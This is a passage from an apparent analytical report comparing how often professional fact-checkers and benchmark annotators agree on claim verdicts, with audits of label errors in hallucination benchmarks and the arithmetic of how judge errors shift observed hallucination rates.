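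Marietta, Barker and Bowser (2015), in *Fact-Checking Polarized Politics*, reached the opposite conclusion about the same three organisations. They compared what the three had published on whether climate change is real, how much influence racism has, and what the national debt will lead to. They found substantial differences in both the questions the organisations asked and the answers they gave, and concluded that fact-checks were of limited use to citizens who want to know which version of a disputed reality to believe. According to Lee and colleagues' summary, the organisations agreed about climate change and disagreed about the debt, and only PolitiFact had addressed racism.

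Amazeen compared verdicts on the same claim in the same advertisement, while Marietta and colleagues compared how organisations treated a whole subject. Two organisations can leave different impressions of a subject without contradicting each other. If one checks a senator's figure for the size of the debt and the other checks a governor's warning that the debt will ruin the economy, the first may well publish a True and the second a False. The material differed too, since advertisements often make claims about votes or budgets, for which there are official records, but no record settles what the national debt will do to the economy. Amazeen's result is therefore evidence about claims with a clear factual answer, and Marietta and colleagues' result is a reason not to extend it to contested subjects.

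Markowitz and colleagues also report almost complete agreement on whether statements were true or false, but their main comparison left little room for disagreement. The *Post*'s database contained only false or misleading statements, so any Trump statement in it that PolitiFact had rated Half True or worse had, by definition, a negative verdict from both. The 397 shared statements (77% of the 513) show that the organisations had noticed the same statements, but the *Post* could not have disagreed by rating any of them true.

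The 64 statements that PolitiFact rated True or Mostly True are more informative, because the *Post* could have listed them as false but listed only one. If the *Post* had been adding Trump's statements to its database regardless of their truth, it should have listed far more of them. The contrast with 77% is somewhat exaggerated, since the researchers searched for these 64 by exact wording and for the others by hand, but only a very poor search could explain the whole gap.

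Their comparison with Snopes and FactCheck.org also found no disagreement about veracity. It covered just 21 statements, all checked by FactCheck.org and eight also checked by Snopes. PolitiFact had rated only three of the 21 True or Mostly True, so this sample too provides little evidence about whether the organisations agree when a claim is accurate.

### Why two organisations rate the same claim differently

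Lee and colleagues' program matched 749 claims on Snopes to claims on PolitiFact. The ratings agreed for 521 (69.6%) and differed for 228 (30.4%). The researchers then read the 228 pairs to find out why the ratings differed.

| Reason for the difference | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Snopes used a finer set of labels | 98 |
| The organisations focused on different parts of the claim | 59 |
| The claims were similar but the key fact was different | 57 |
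| One organisation checked before the evidence was in | 13 |
| The verdicts contradicted each other | 1 |

Snopes has labels, such as Miscaptioned, Scam and Satire, that have no equivalent on PolitiFact's Truth-O-Meter. If Snopes calls a photograph miscaptioned and PolitiFact calls the caption false, readers learn the same thing from both.

Snopes and PolitiFact focused on different things when they checked a rumour that members of Congress had voted themselves a 21% pay rise in 2022. Both found that salaries had not changed since 2009. Snopes rated the claim False, but PolitiFact rated it Mostly False because the spending bill had increased the budgets for lawmakers' offices.

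The 57 pairs with different key facts should not have been in the comparison. In one pair, Snopes rated the claim that five people died during the Capitol riot of January 6, 2021 as True, and PolitiFact rated the claim that only one person died as False. The program counted this as a disagreement, although the verdicts support each other.

Snopes and PolitiFact rated a rumour differently because they rated it at different times. The rumour was that the rapper DMX had received a COVID-19 vaccine days before his heart attack. Snopes rated it Unproven on April 9, 2021, and PolitiFact rated it False three days later, citing Snopes' article.

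The one contradiction concerned a widely shared post claiming Ben Carson had said that illegal immigrants caught voting should lose their citizenship. In a 2014 column, Carson had written that "anyone" involved in voter fraud should be deported and have their citizenship revoked. Snopes took "anyone" to refer to immigrants and rated the post Mostly True, while PolitiFact pointed out that it could include any American and rated it Mostly False.

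Lee and colleagues conclude that the two organisations agree closely once minor rating differences are set aside. This conclusion depends on how they sorted the cases. The Carson case could easily have been classed as "different focus", since nobody disputed what the column said. The pay-rise case could have counted as a disagreement, since PolitiFact found an element of truth in the claim and Snopes found none. The researchers do not report how often they agreed with one another before discussing the difficult cases.

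The researchers also examined only the pairs with different ratings. The program's matches were correct about 75% of the time in testing, which suggests that roughly 187 of the 749 pairs were not the same claim. They found 57 of these mismatches among the 228 pairs with different ratings, so the other 130 or so would be among the 521 pairs that seemed to agree. Unrelated claims can easily get the same rating when most fact-checks rate the claim False.

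After removing only the 57 mismatches that the researchers found among the disagreements, the organisations gave the same rating to 521 of 692 claims, or 75%. Also removing the 130 mismatches expected among the agreements lowers this to about 391 of 562, or 70%, the same rate as before any were removed. The estimate of 130 is rough, because the program may have been more or less precise on Snopes' rumours than on the candidates' statements used to test it. But removing mismatches only from the disagreements will always raise the agreement rate.

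### Professionals who rate the same articles

Having several checkers rate the same items avoids the problem of matching claims. For *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (Allen, Arechar and colleagues, 2021), the researchers hired three professionals who had logged a combined total of more than 2,000 hours of fact-checking on the freelancing site Upwork. Facebook supplied the articles, which its software had selected because they were widely shared, dealt with civic or health topics, or seemed likely to be misleading. The checkers spent up to 30 minutes researching each of 207 articles and rated it true, misleading, false or "can't tell".

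All three fact-checkers gave the same rating to 49.3% of the articles. Two of the three agreed on another 42.0%, and all three differed on 8.7%. Kappa was 0.38.

Unanimity makes the disagreement sound worse than it was between any two people. When all three agree, so do all three possible pairs of checkers. When two of them agree, one pair in three does. The average rate of agreement between two checkers was therefore

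0.493 + 0.420 / 3 = 0.633

This is almost the same as the 64% on which PolitiFact and the *Post* agreed in Lim's sample. The two studies used different material and scales, so the closeness is partly a coincidence, but it still suggests that the poor result was not limited to freelancers.

After a trial with 20 articles, the researchers discussed the largest disagreements with the checkers and concluded that these were reasoned differences of opinion, not misunderstandings or careless work. The checkers then rated the remaining articles without consulting each other.

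The fact-checkers also scored each article on seven questions about its accuracy, and the researchers averaged each checker's seven scores. The correlation between two checkers' averages was 0.62 overall, 0.69 for the 98 nonpolitical articles and 0.56 for the 109 political ones. The checkers agreed less on political articles, but they were far from unanimous on nonpolitical ones too.

Arnold describes similar results from a study by Aslett and colleagues, published in *Nature* in December 2023. Four to six professionals rated each of 265 news articles as either true or false/misleading. They were unanimous on 44.6%, with a kappa of 0.42. More raters make unanimity harder, so the lower percentage does not mean these checkers agreed less than the three from Upwork. For example, if five checkers choose between two verdicts and each has an independent 15% chance of departing from the usual one,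 any two will agree on about 75% of the articles, but all five will give the usual verdict on only 44% (0.85⁵).

One professional's opinion is thus a shaky basis for a verdict, but an average of several is much steadier. Allen and colleagues had four professional journalists rate the same 207 articles. The correlation between any two of them averaged 0.67, and the correlation between their average score and that of the three fact-checkers was 0.81. Statisticians would expect an improvement of this kind. If the ratings of two people have a correlation of *r*, and their individual quirks are independent, then the reliability of the average of *k* such people is

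*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

For *r* = 0.62, this gives 0.62 for one checker and 0.83 for three. Averaging removes only individual quirks, so a mistaken belief shared by all three checkers will remain in their average.

Neither experiment reproduces how a fact-checking organisation works. The professionals had no editor, no vote and no archive of earlier rulings to keep them consistent. They also judged whole articles, so one checker might react to a misleading headline and another to the accurate text below it. Organisations might agree more often on a single well-defined claim. But the freelancers may be the more relevant comparison for benchmarks, since annotators also tend to work alone.

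### Rare contradictions and frequent differences

Fact-checkers often rate the same claim differently, though they rarely contradict each other. Researchers have presented these as rival findings, but the same set of ratings can support both. Lee and colleagues' 749 pairs of ratings show either frequent or rare disagreement, depending on which differences the reader counts.

| What counts as a difference | Differing pairs | Rate |
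|---|---|---|
| Any difference in rating | 228 of 749 | 30.4% |
| The same, without the 57 pairs about different facts | 171 of 692 | 24.7% |
| Also ignoring the finer labels on Snopes | 73 of 692 | 10.5% |
| Also ignoring differences in timing | 60 of 692 | 8.7% |
| Also ignoring differences in focus | 1 of 692 | 0.1% |

The lowest figure shows whether two organisations ever report incompatible facts, and the highest shows how often the recorded label would change if the other organisation had supplied it. When Lee and colleagues combined True with Mostly True and False with Mostly False, the number of pairs with different ratings fell only from 228 to 193.

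A benchmark stores a label without the article that explains it, so its users are in the same position as the researcher. Whether the same differences matter for a benchmark depends on why they arise.

A benchmark maker can avoid pairs about different facts by giving every annotator the same list of claims, so that a verdict on five deaths is never compared with a verdict on one. Prescribing one set of labels, defined in advance, would prevent most of the differences caused by Snopes' extra categories, and fixing a date for the evidence would prevent cases like the DMX rumour. These measures take little effort, and together they would address 168 of the 228 differences. Any disagreement that remained would be more serious, because different labels or evidence dates could no longer explain it.

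Differences in focus are harder to remove, because a benchmark has to give each claim a label. Suppose a model writes that members of Congress gave themselves a 21% pay rise. An annotator who thinks only of salaries will mark the claim false. Another who remembers the office budgets may see some truth in it, but with only two labels has to choose true or false. The hallucination rate will differ depending on the annotator's focus, even though a human reader can see from the two organisations' articles that they agree on every fact.

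If the benchmark maker split the sentence into a claim about salaries and a claim about office budgets, annotators would probably agree on each. But the sentence doesn't mention office budgets, so someone must first decide whether it makes that claim. Splitting therefore moves the disagreement from judging claims to extracting them. Kappa between annotators doesn't measure this disagreement, because they all receive the same list of claims.

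Collapsing the scale is similarly limited because it hides differences between ratings on the same side of the cut and turns small differences across it into contradictions, as it did in Lim's working paper. A benchmark with two labels always has such a cut. If many of its claims are half-truths, annotators who would differ by only one step on PolitiFact's scale will give opposite labels.

Benchmark makers should also decide on any adjustment before anyone sees the ratings. If they review only the disagreements and find a reason to discount each one, they can bring almost any dataset close to perfect agreement. Reviewing a random sample of the agreements in the same way would show how many are accidental.

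### Whether agreement shows accuracy

The agreement studies grew partly out of an argument about whether fact-checking is possible at all. Uscinski and Butler (2013), in *The Epistemology of Fact Checking*, held that its methods do not stand up to scientific scrutiny. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Fact-checkers have no sound method for choosing which statements to check.
2. They treat a statement that contains several facts as if it were a single fact.
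3. They rate predictions as accurate or inaccurate before the events have happened.
4. These practices make sense only if facts are unambiguous and leave no room for interpretation, so that there can be no genuine political debate about them.
5. Many political statements do leave room for interpretation. When a politician's claim conflicts with the facts as a fact-checker sees them, the conflict may therefore be a legitimate dispute and not an error by the politician.

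Of these premises, the agreement studies most clearly support the one about multiple facts. On the congressional pay rise, two organisations each gave a single rating covering both salaries and budgets, and their ratings differed because they weighed the two differently. The small overlap between organisations shows that selection varies greatly between newsrooms, though a newsroom can choose claims unsystematically and still judge each one correctly.

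Predictions also pose a real but limited difficulty. A journalist can check whether a politician has quoted a published forecast correctly, but nobody can check in advance whether a bill will destroy a million jobs. The mistake is to present a verdict on the quotation as a verdict on the prediction.

Fact-checkers don't need the premise that facts are unambiguous. An editor can accept, as Adair did, that reasonable people sometimes disagree about a claim, and still hold that some claims are plainly false. Both the high agreement at the far end of the Truth-O-Meter and the confusion in the middle fit this more modest view.

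Amazeen replied to the critique that Uscinski and Butler had drawn examples from outlets that did not check facts regularly or consistently, which was the same kind of selection effect they complained about. Amazeen also argued that they had generalised too far and had not measured how common the faults were, and offered the study of consistency between fact-checkers as positive evidence. If verdicts were arbitrary, organisations working separately should often reach different ones.

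Uscinski (2015), in *The Epistemology of Fact Checking (Is Still Naïve)*, answered that agreement does not show accuracy. Fact-checkers might agree because they all have access to the truth or because they share political biases. Uscinski added that Amazeen had ignored the distinction between verifiable facts and claims that are unverifiable, such as those about the future, or contestable, such as those about what causes political and economic events.

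On the logic, Uscinski is right. Disagreement and agreement do not provide equally strong evidence. If two checkers who interpret claims the same way give opposite true-or-false verdicts on a share *d* of them, one checker is wrong each time, so their error rates must add up to at least *d*:

*e*₁ + *e*₂ ≥ *d*

If two fact-checkers reach opposite verdicts on 10% of claims, one of them is wrong each time, so their average error rate is at least 5%. High agreement refutes the charge that verdicts are arbitrary, but even checkers who never reach opposite verdicts could have any error rate, because both could be making the same mistakes.

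Fact-checkers can share errors for reasons unrelated to politics. Two organisations that rely on the Bureau of Labor Statistics will both be wrong if the bureau is. PolitiFact's checklist for its journalists also includes a search for earlier fact-checks, whose sources they can confirm for themselves. The Duke Reporters' Lab's *Vast gaps in fact-checking across the U.S. allow politicians to elude scrutiny* notes that fact-checkers sometimes cite each other's work when a claim reappears. This is sensible journalism, but it means that two published verdicts are not independent measurements. Labels from annotators who all consult the same Wikipedia article are not independent either.

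Some evidence bears on political bias. Allen and colleagues asked 1,128 Americans, recruited online, to rate the same articles from only the headline and opening lines, and formed groups with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans. When participants could see an article's publisher, the average rating of a group of 22 had a correlation of 0.66 with the average of the three fact-checkers, slightly above the 0.62 between individual fact-checkers. This comparison favors the crowd a little, because an average is easier to match than one person's ratings. If the fact-checkers' verdicts had mainly expressed a partisan view, a politically balanced group should not have matched them so well.

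But Democrats agreed with the fact-checkers more than Republicans did, even on nonpolitical articles. This could mean that the fact-checkers lean towards the Democrats, or that the Democrats in this sample judged the articles better. The ratings alone cannot show which explanation is right, because the experiment measured accuracy only against the fact-checkers' own opinion.

Markowitz and colleagues came closer to an independent test by rechecking ten of Trump's statements without using published fact-checks as sources. All four researchers agreed on eight statements. On each of the other two, one researcher thought the evidence was too ambiguous to call the statement false. Their conclusions supported the published ratings, but ten statements are far too few to estimate an error rate, and the researchers knew that both organisations had already checked them. A stronger test would use claims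 that were uncertain when fact-checkers rated them but that later evidence settled, such as estimates of a death toll made before the official count.

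## Whether benchmark labels can be trusted

To score a system, a benchmark maker needs gold labels, and the people who supply them face the same difficulties as professional fact-checkers. The disagreement among fact-checkers therefore suggests an argument against trusting the labels:

1. Professionals who check the same claim give different verdicts on a substantial share of claims.
2. The claims in factuality benchmarks are similar to the ones professionals check.
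3. Benchmark makers take no more care over labels than professionals take over verdicts.
4. Therefore, a similar share of benchmark labels is wrong or has no single right answer.

Fact-checkers do differ on a substantial share of claims, at least when every difference in rating counts. But even if the other premises are true, the conclusion needs correcting, because disagreement only sets a minimum for the error rate. Two raters' average error rate, like that of two fact-checkers, is at least half the share of claims on which they give opposite verdicts.

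### Claims from AI answers

Professionals mostly check claims that sound doubtful, whereas AI answers are full of dates and place names that nobody would dispute, so the two kinds of claim may not be similar. NewsBench offers a good test because specialists with fact-checking experience judged claims from AI answers about politics and current events.

Forum AI, the organisation behind NewsBench, first interviewed senior journalists, policy experts and intelligence professionals about how they assess political information, and turned their answers into guidelines. Less senior specialists then tested the guidelines and helped revise them until their agreement stabilised. To judge a claim, a specialist read it along with the original question, the full answer and the answer's date, and then looked for evidence. Under the guidelines, a claim was "false" only if the evidence clearly contradicted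 it, and ambiguous claims counted as true. At least two specialists rated each test item, and a senior expert settled any disagreement.

Wilde and colleagues report how far the specialists agreed before the senior expert stepped in:

| Judgement | Alpha |
|---|---|
| What type of source the answer cites | 0.83 |
| Whether the answer is politically neutral | 0.72 |
| Whether a state controls the source | 0.69 |
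| Which way a slanted answer leans | 0.65 |
| Whether a claim is true | 0.39 |

The specialists agreed less about truth than about political neutrality, although most people would expect neutrality to be more subjective. The agreement figure for truth comes from about 300 claims and has a 95% confidence interval of 0.26 to 0.51.

Wilde and colleagues chose the test claims so that 20% were unsupported. If two raters each call 20% of the claims false, they will agree on 68% by chance (0.2² + 0.8²). An alpha of 0.39 then means they agree on about 80% (0.68 + 0.39 × 0.32). Of the claims that at least one rater called false, both would call only about a third false. Ordinary AI answers contain a lower proportion of false claims than this test set, so raters would probably disagree on a smaller share of the claims in those answers.

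The specialists' written reasoning also showed that most disagreements were about how strictly to apply the standard. One claim was that most states openly say the UN Security Council has a serious legitimacy deficit, and specialists could reasonably disagree about whether the evidence supported "most states". The rule about ambiguous claims doesn't solve this, because a rater still has to decide whether the evidence contradicts a claim or fails to settle it. The premise that benchmark claims resemble the ones professionals check therefore holds for generalisations like this one, but much less for dates and names.

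NewsBench's AI judge was stricter than the specialists and often rejected claims they had accepted. Senior reviewers checked more than 200 such claims and found that 60% were false or had an identifiable problem. For example, one claim was that "all restrictions" on Iran's missile programme had expired, when some remained. About 85% of the judge's "false" verdicts were correct or defensible, counting those the specialists had agreed with.

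This is weaker evidence against the specialists' labels than it may seem. The 60% includes ambiguous claims, which the guidelines told the specialists to call true. The review also covered only claims that the specialists accepted and the judge rejected, so it could find false claims the specialists had missed but not true claims they had wrongly rejected.

### Benchmarks made from published fact-checks

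Some benchmarks use claims that professionals chose to check. AVeriTeC has 4,568 such claims from 50 fact-checking organisations, according to *ClaimCheck* (2025). Annotators broke each fact-check into questions, answered them with evidence from the web, wrote a justification and chose one of four verdicts. *AVeriTeC* (2023) reports a kappa of 0.62 between annotators. This is higher than the 0.47 between PolitiFact and *The Washington Post* in Lim's sample, but AVeriTeC's annotators worked from the same instructions and labels.

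*How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) points out that one of the four labels, "conflicting evidence/cherry-picking", combines two decisions. Sources conflict when one report says crime rose and another says it fell. A mayor who quotes only the best month is cherry-picking, even if every source agrees on the figures. Annotators can't apply such a label consistently, and none of the systems that Usmanova and colleagues tested could predict it well.

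A benchmark maker can also reuse published ratings. For *Facts are Harder Than Opinions*, Saju, Bleier and colleagues (2025) assembled 61,514 claims in 30 languages and converted every organisation's ratings into five labels. "Pants on Fire" became "False", and "Half True" became "Partly False/Misleading". These labels are based on professional reporting, but usually from only one newsroom, because two organisations seldom check the same claim. The rumour about a congressional pay rise would be "False" if the label came from Snopes and "Mostly False" if it came from PolitiFact. For this kind of benchmark, the premises about similar claims and similar care are true almost by definition, and the labels reflect the disagreement between newsrooms.

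### How many errors annotators miss

Most benchmark makers can't afford to check claims the way a newsroom does, and for years many relied on crowd workers. In 2024, Wei and colleagues introduced SAFE and compared its verdicts with crowd workers' labels on about 16,000 claims, finding that the two agreed on 72%. The researchers then examined 100 of the disagreements and judged SAFE correct in 76. If that sample was typical, about 21% of the crowd workers' labels were wrong (0.28 × 0.76). The researchers took this as a sign that AI could outperform human annotators. But crowd workers are not fact-checkers, so the comparison showed that SAFE was better than a cheap source of labels, not that it was better than careful checking.

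More qualified annotators miss errors too. Cecil and Freedman (2026), in *Beyond Majority Vote*, collected chatbot answers to questions about cystic fibrosis and children's infectious diseases. Medical professionals, medical students and AI researchers read the answers section by section and marked any section with an error. At least two people read each of 1,741 sections that contained claims. The readers of a section all agreed in 77% of cases, but they all marked an error in only six sections. Agreement between readers, as measured by alpha, was 0.15.

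Cecil and Freedman then had GPT-5 look for errors in the same text. They asked a group of medical experts and a group of fact-checkers certified by the recruitment platform Prolific to adjudicate 834 doubtful sections, mostly ones where the annotators disagreed with each other or with GPT-5. Both groups found errors in most of the sections. By their verdicts, a typical first annotator had caught only about 20% of the errors, while GPT-5 had caught 71% according to the medical experts and 80% according to the fact-checkers.

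The choice of labels greatly changed how well GPT-5 appeared to detect errors. Only 2% of its error reports were correct when measured against the sections on which the first annotators were unanimous, but 90% were correct once the adjudicators' verdicts were added. A developer who trusted the original labels would have rejected a useful detector because of its apparent false alarms.

The adjudicators' verdicts probably overstate how much the first annotators missed. Adjudicators saw comments explaining the suspected errors and may have been persuaded by comments that were wrong. They also counted as errors some missing information and faulty citations, which the first annotators' instructions had left out. But medical experts gave an initial opinion before reading the comments, and 35% of those opinions reported a major error.

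The adjudicators also disagreed among themselves. Two medical experts judging the same section agreed 81% of the time, and two fact-checkers agreed 67% of the time. Alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.05 for the medical experts, because they called nearly everything an error and would often have agreed by chance. The sections were picked because they were doubtful, so agreement would probably be higher on a random sample.

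Cecil and Freedman repeated the exercise on MedExpert, an existing benchmark in which most answers had a single annotator. Medical experts confirmed an error in 78% of the sections where GPT-5 flagged one and the benchmark had none. Some of these errors were trivial or outside MedExpert's intended scope, such as a remark about the use of stirrups during amniocentesis. Others could harm someone, such as a claim about how much bleeding is normal after the procedure.

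### Testing specialists with known answers

Adjudicators have no answer key, so their verdicts can't show how often specialists are right. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) hid claims with known labels among the ones they asked specialists to check, so that they could measure the specialists' accuracy on those claims.

The claims came from deep research reports, which are long surveys of the scientific literature that AI systems write after searching the web. The specialists were PhD students in fields such as public health and control theory, each with at least one first-author publication. They proposed research questions in their own areas, received reports on them, and chose the three they felt most confident checking. They received full pay only if they did well enough on the hidden claims.

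The researchers made most of the hidden claims by inserting an error into a real sentence. In one, they swapped two studies' authors. In another, they changed "about one ARG per 1,000 bacterial cells" to one per 300 (an ARG is an antibiotic resistance gene). In a third, they changed one factor among several into the primary factor. For the supported claims, they chose narrow statements with a citation and confirmed that the source backed them. When the researchers later revealed the hidden claims, the specialists accepted 99.3% of the labels.

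Working alone, the specialists judged 87 of the 143 hidden claims correctly (60.8%), which is poor. Rejecting every claim would have scored 84%, because the researchers aimed for four unsupported claims for every supported one, and 120 of the 143 claims in the final test set contained an inserted error. The specialists' score therefore mainly reflects how often they noticed an inserted error, and it doesn't mean that 39% of expert labels are wrong in general. They caught between 64 and 87 of the 120 errors, depending on how they did on the 23 supported claims.

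In the rest of the test set, only 27% of claims were unsupported. If the specialists had recognised every supported claim and caught 64 of 120 errors, about 13% of their labels on such a mixture would be wrong (0.27 × 56/120), all of them missed errors. Inserted errors may also be easier or harder to spot than natural ones.

The specialists then audited the verdicts of three AI systems, each stronger than the last. They saw the AI's verdict and reasons, and changed their own label if the AI's reasons were better than theirs. Their accuracy rose to 80% after the first audit, about 86% after the second and 90.9% after the third.

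One explanation is that they simply deferred to better and better AI. Huang and colleagues published a breakdown that tests this for the first audit. Converted from percentages into claims, it looks like this:

| Before the audit | Claims | Specialist right afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist and AI both right | 64 | 64 |
| Specialist right, AI wrong | 23 | 19 |
| Specialist wrong, AI right | 40 | 32 |
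| Both wrong | 16 | 0 |
| Total | 143 | 115 |

If the specialists had copied the AI every time, they would have got 104 right. They got 115, because they usually adopted its correct verdicts and resisted its wrong ones. So deference doesn't explain the first gain. It could explain more of the later gains, since the AI systems were stronger and those rounds have no similar breakdown. No comparison group took a second look without AI, so some of the improvement may come from the extra time.

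The last row of the table suggests that an audit that starts from disagreement can miss shared mistakes. When the specialist and the AI had made the same mistake, their agreement gave no reason to recheck the label, and none of the 16 labels improved.

There is also a risk of circularity, because the researchers' own checker supplied the verdicts for the second and third audits and later scored highest on the finished benchmark. It scored 83% with GPT-4.1 and 87% with GPT-5, while SAFE scored 56%. Circularity is probably not the main cause of such a large gap, but a checker has an advantage on labels that were revised partly in response to its own arguments. The hidden claims avoid this problem because the researchers fixed their answers in advance.

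### What label audits have found

Other researchers have checked existing benchmarks for bad labels. The largest of these audits, *Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025), covered 1,749 examples from 14 benchmarks. The task in each was to decide whether a document supports a statement, which tests faithfulness.

Checking every example by hand would have taken too long, at about four minutes each, so the researchers had four language models judge the examples and kept those where at least one model disagreed with the benchmark's label. Three AI judges then discarded cases in which the model's reasoning was flawed. Two of the researchers read each of the remaining 344 examples.

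| Result of the manual check | Examples | Share of all 1,749 |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark label wrong | 117 | 6.7% |
| Ambiguous | 159 | 9.1% |
| Model wrong | 68 | 3.9% |

Roughly 16% of the labels were wrong or debatable. Many of the ambiguous examples depended on context or background knowledge. In one, the document referred to a football team as "United" and the statement called it the "Red Devils". Readers may reject the statement if they don't know that this is Manchester United's nickname. In other examples, the label depended on whether 1,000 is an acceptable way to report 1,000.3.

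The true share of bad labels could be higher, since the researchers never read the examples where all four models' answers matched the label. They had also already removed about 42% of the original material because an AI model classified the statements as ambiguous or unverifiable. But the auditors were also fallible. In their first round, they agreed on only 52% of the examples they read, and they had to go back over many of them.

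Correcting the labels moved MiniCheck, a small model trained specially for this task, from second place to fifth among the nine systems. It also reduced the number of "not attributable" labels from 869 to 693 and raised the number of "attributable" labels from 872 to 897. Annotators seem to have been too strict more often than too lenient in these benchmarks, the opposite of what Cecil and Freedman found in long medical answers. A likely reason is that people overlook errors when reading a long answer but notice small mismatches when comparing one statement with one document.

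Huang and colleagues also rechecked labels where their checker disagreed with a benchmark. On SciFact, a set of scientific claims paired with abstracts, the checker disagreed with 29 of 188 labels. In 12 cases, the abstract didn't justify the label. For the other 17, specialists compared the checker's reasoning with the benchmark's, without knowing which was which. They favored the checker in four cases, the benchmark in six and neither in seven. At least 16 of the 188 labels (8.5%) therefore look wrong.

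One of the 12 labels marked as supported the claim that the gene CHEK2 is not associated with breast cancer. The abstract reported no convincing association for common variants of the gene, but it also described a rare mutation that appeared to double the risk, although the estimate was too imprecise to confirm this. The specialists corrected the label, and a careful journalist would have done the same.

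Huang and colleagues got a far worse result when they rechecked ExpertQA, in which specialists had rated AI answers in their own fields. The checker disagreed with 90 of 200 labels. The researchers judged 14 of those 90 sentences impossible to label, including a suggestion that the user narrow down the question. Specialists then relabelled 30 of the rest without seeing either verdict, and agreed with the checker on 28. But they could use AI tools, which may have led them to make the same mistakes as the checker. The 200 labels were also drawn equally from "definitely correct" and "definitely incorrect", so the results don't give an error rate for ExpertQA as a whole.

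Usmanova and colleagues sampled 40 apparent model errors from four fact-checking benchmarks, including AVeriTeC and SciFact. Two Claude models classified the errors, and both attributed 38% of them to a wrong or debatable label. This is weaker evidence than the other audits, because no person made the classifications and the two models agreed only moderately (kappa = 0.55). The 38% is also a share of apparent errors, not of all labels.

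The audits support the argument's conclusion that some labels are wrong and others have no single right answer. They don't support a single figure for all benchmarks, because the share of such labels depends on the length of the text, the subject and the wording of the labels. No audit has had specialists check a random sample of labels without AI.

### Agreement on the wrong evidence

Some benchmark makers report much higher agreement than NewsBench's 0.39. In *Halluscoring 2026* (2026), the report of a hallucination-detection competition, two annotators labelled answers from 17 models and reached a kappa of 0.94 to 0.98. JSFactCheckBench's annotators, who also saw the evidence, agreed on the truth of 94% of the claims they relabelled.

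HalluScoring gave its annotators a verified answer and supporting evidence for every question, so they only had to compare two texts. NewsBench's specialists had to find evidence and decide whether it was good enough. Searching adds a large source of disagreement, because two people may find different pages. Giving everyone the same passage removes that disagreement, but it also removes the chance that one of them will find a better source.

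Suppose a benchmark maker supplies the right passage for 90% of claims and an outdated or irrelevant one for the other 10%. If raters interpret any passage the same way 97% of the time, they will agree on 97% of the labels, even though 10% of the labels rest on bad evidence. Adding more raters won't reveal the bad evidence, because they will all read the same passages.

One claim in SciFact shows how much the choice of evidence matters. It states that ADHD medications do not increase the risk of serious cardiovascular events in young and middle-aged adults. The abstract supplied with it supports the claim, and two raters who read it would probably agree that it does. But Huang and colleagues found newer research with longer follow-up that reports a modest increase in cardiovascular disease. Unlike raters who saw only the abstract, someone who knew of both studies would have to weigh them,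 and might still accept the claim because the newer study covers a wider range of conditions.

Raters can also agree because they share the wrong criterion. Valjakka and colleagues warn that when raters judge faithfulness to a reference, their agreement doesn't show that their labels measure factual correctness. The researchers didn't record how often their own annotators looked beyond the reference, so it is unclear how many of those labels depend on the reference alone.

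None of this is a problem for a benchmark meant to measure faithfulness. For a benchmark of factual correctness, having two people search for evidence separately would be a more informative test of whether the label depends on who assigned it, although they would agree less often.

### Ways to settle a label

A benchmark maker who has several verdicts on a claim usually needs to combine them into one label. The simplest method is a majority vote, which works well when raters make occasional, unrelated mistakes. If three raters are each right 80% of the time, the majority is right about 90% of the time (0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2).

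But voting makes things worse when most raters overlook the same kind of error. In the medical study, a typical first annotator caught about 20% of errors. If three such annotators work independently, at least two will catch a given error about 10% of the time (0.2³ + 3 × 0.2² × 0.8), and at least one will catch it 49% of the time (1 − 0.8³). For long answers, it is therefore better to investigate any error that even one annotator reports than to rely on a majority vote.

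In adjudication, a further judge examines the disputed claims, as NewsBench's senior experts did, and can read each side's reasons instead of just counting votes. The method resembles an editors' meeting at PolitiFact, except that one person often decides alone. As the medical study showed, a second adjudicator may well decide differently, and the final label doesn't show this. Adjudication also can't correct a mistake that nobody disputes. Adding an AI judge to the first round helps by producing more disputes, although people and AI can still miss the same error.

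Another option is to keep the spread of verdicts. When Cecil and Freedman compared readers' overall impressions with the errors in each section, they gave disputed sections a fractional value, such as a third of an error when one of three adjudicators found one. This suits claims about "most states", where reasonable people apply different standards and a single label would be arbitrary. It is less suitable when one person has found a source that the others missed, because the claim is then false and should be labeled that way. A benchmark maker needs the raters' reasons as well as their verdicts to tell these cases apart.

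Benchmark makers can also leave labels open to revision. In DeepFact, every label comes with a written justification, and a new system whose verdict differs can submit evidence against it. A human or AI auditor then decides whether to change the label. Labels can therefore be updated for new evidence as well as corrected for old mistakes, much as the *Post* would revise a rating when new information changed its factual basis.

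Revision took fairly little time, as the specialists spent 65.5% of their time on the first, unaided round and the rest on the three audits combined. Checking a random three-quarters of the disputes in each round would have given almost the same final accuracy as checking them all (89.5% against 90.9%). Requiring both a person and an AI auditor to approve each change also made little difference (90.2%).

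The main risk is that labels will gradually match the systems that challenge them. Huang and colleagues plan to bring specialists back whenever revisions have changed more than 5% of the labels. Auditing a random sample of undisputed labels would also help, because it could uncover mistakes that the systems and the auditors share. Revision also makes scores harder to compare over time. A model can gain or lose points when only the labels have changed, so anyone publishing a score has to state which version of the benchmark they used.

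## How label errors change a hallucination rate

An AI judge can label 96% of claims correctly and still produce a hallucination rate nearly twice the true one. It can pass false claims or flag true ones, and these errors cancel out only if they are equally common. They usually aren't when false claims are rare, because there are far more true claims to flag by mistake than false claims to miss.

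### From the true rate to the observed rate

Let *p* be the true share of false claims, *s* the share of false claims that the judge catches, and *c* the share of true claims that it passes. The observed claim-level hallucination rate *r* is the false claims it catches plus the true claims it wrongly flags:

*r* = *ps* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *c*)

Suppose *s* is 80% and *c* is 97%, and the judge checks 10,000 claims from each of two models.

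| | Model with a true rate of 3% | Model with a true rate of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| False claims | 300 | 100 |
| False claims flagged | 240 | 80 |
| True claims flagged | 291 | 297 |
| All flags | 531 | 377 |
| Observed rate | 5.3% | 3.8% |

More than half of the flags against the weaker model are wrong, as are nearly four-fifths of those against the stronger one. The weaker model makes three times as many errors, but its observed hallucination rate is only 1.4 times as high. A model that made no errors would still have an observed rate of 3%.

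The same judge makes a very inaccurate model look better than it is. If 40% of a model's claims were false, the observed rate would be about 34%. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, derive the point at which the two kinds of mistake balance. In the notation used here it is

*p* = (1 − *c*) / ((1 − *c*) + (1 − *s*))

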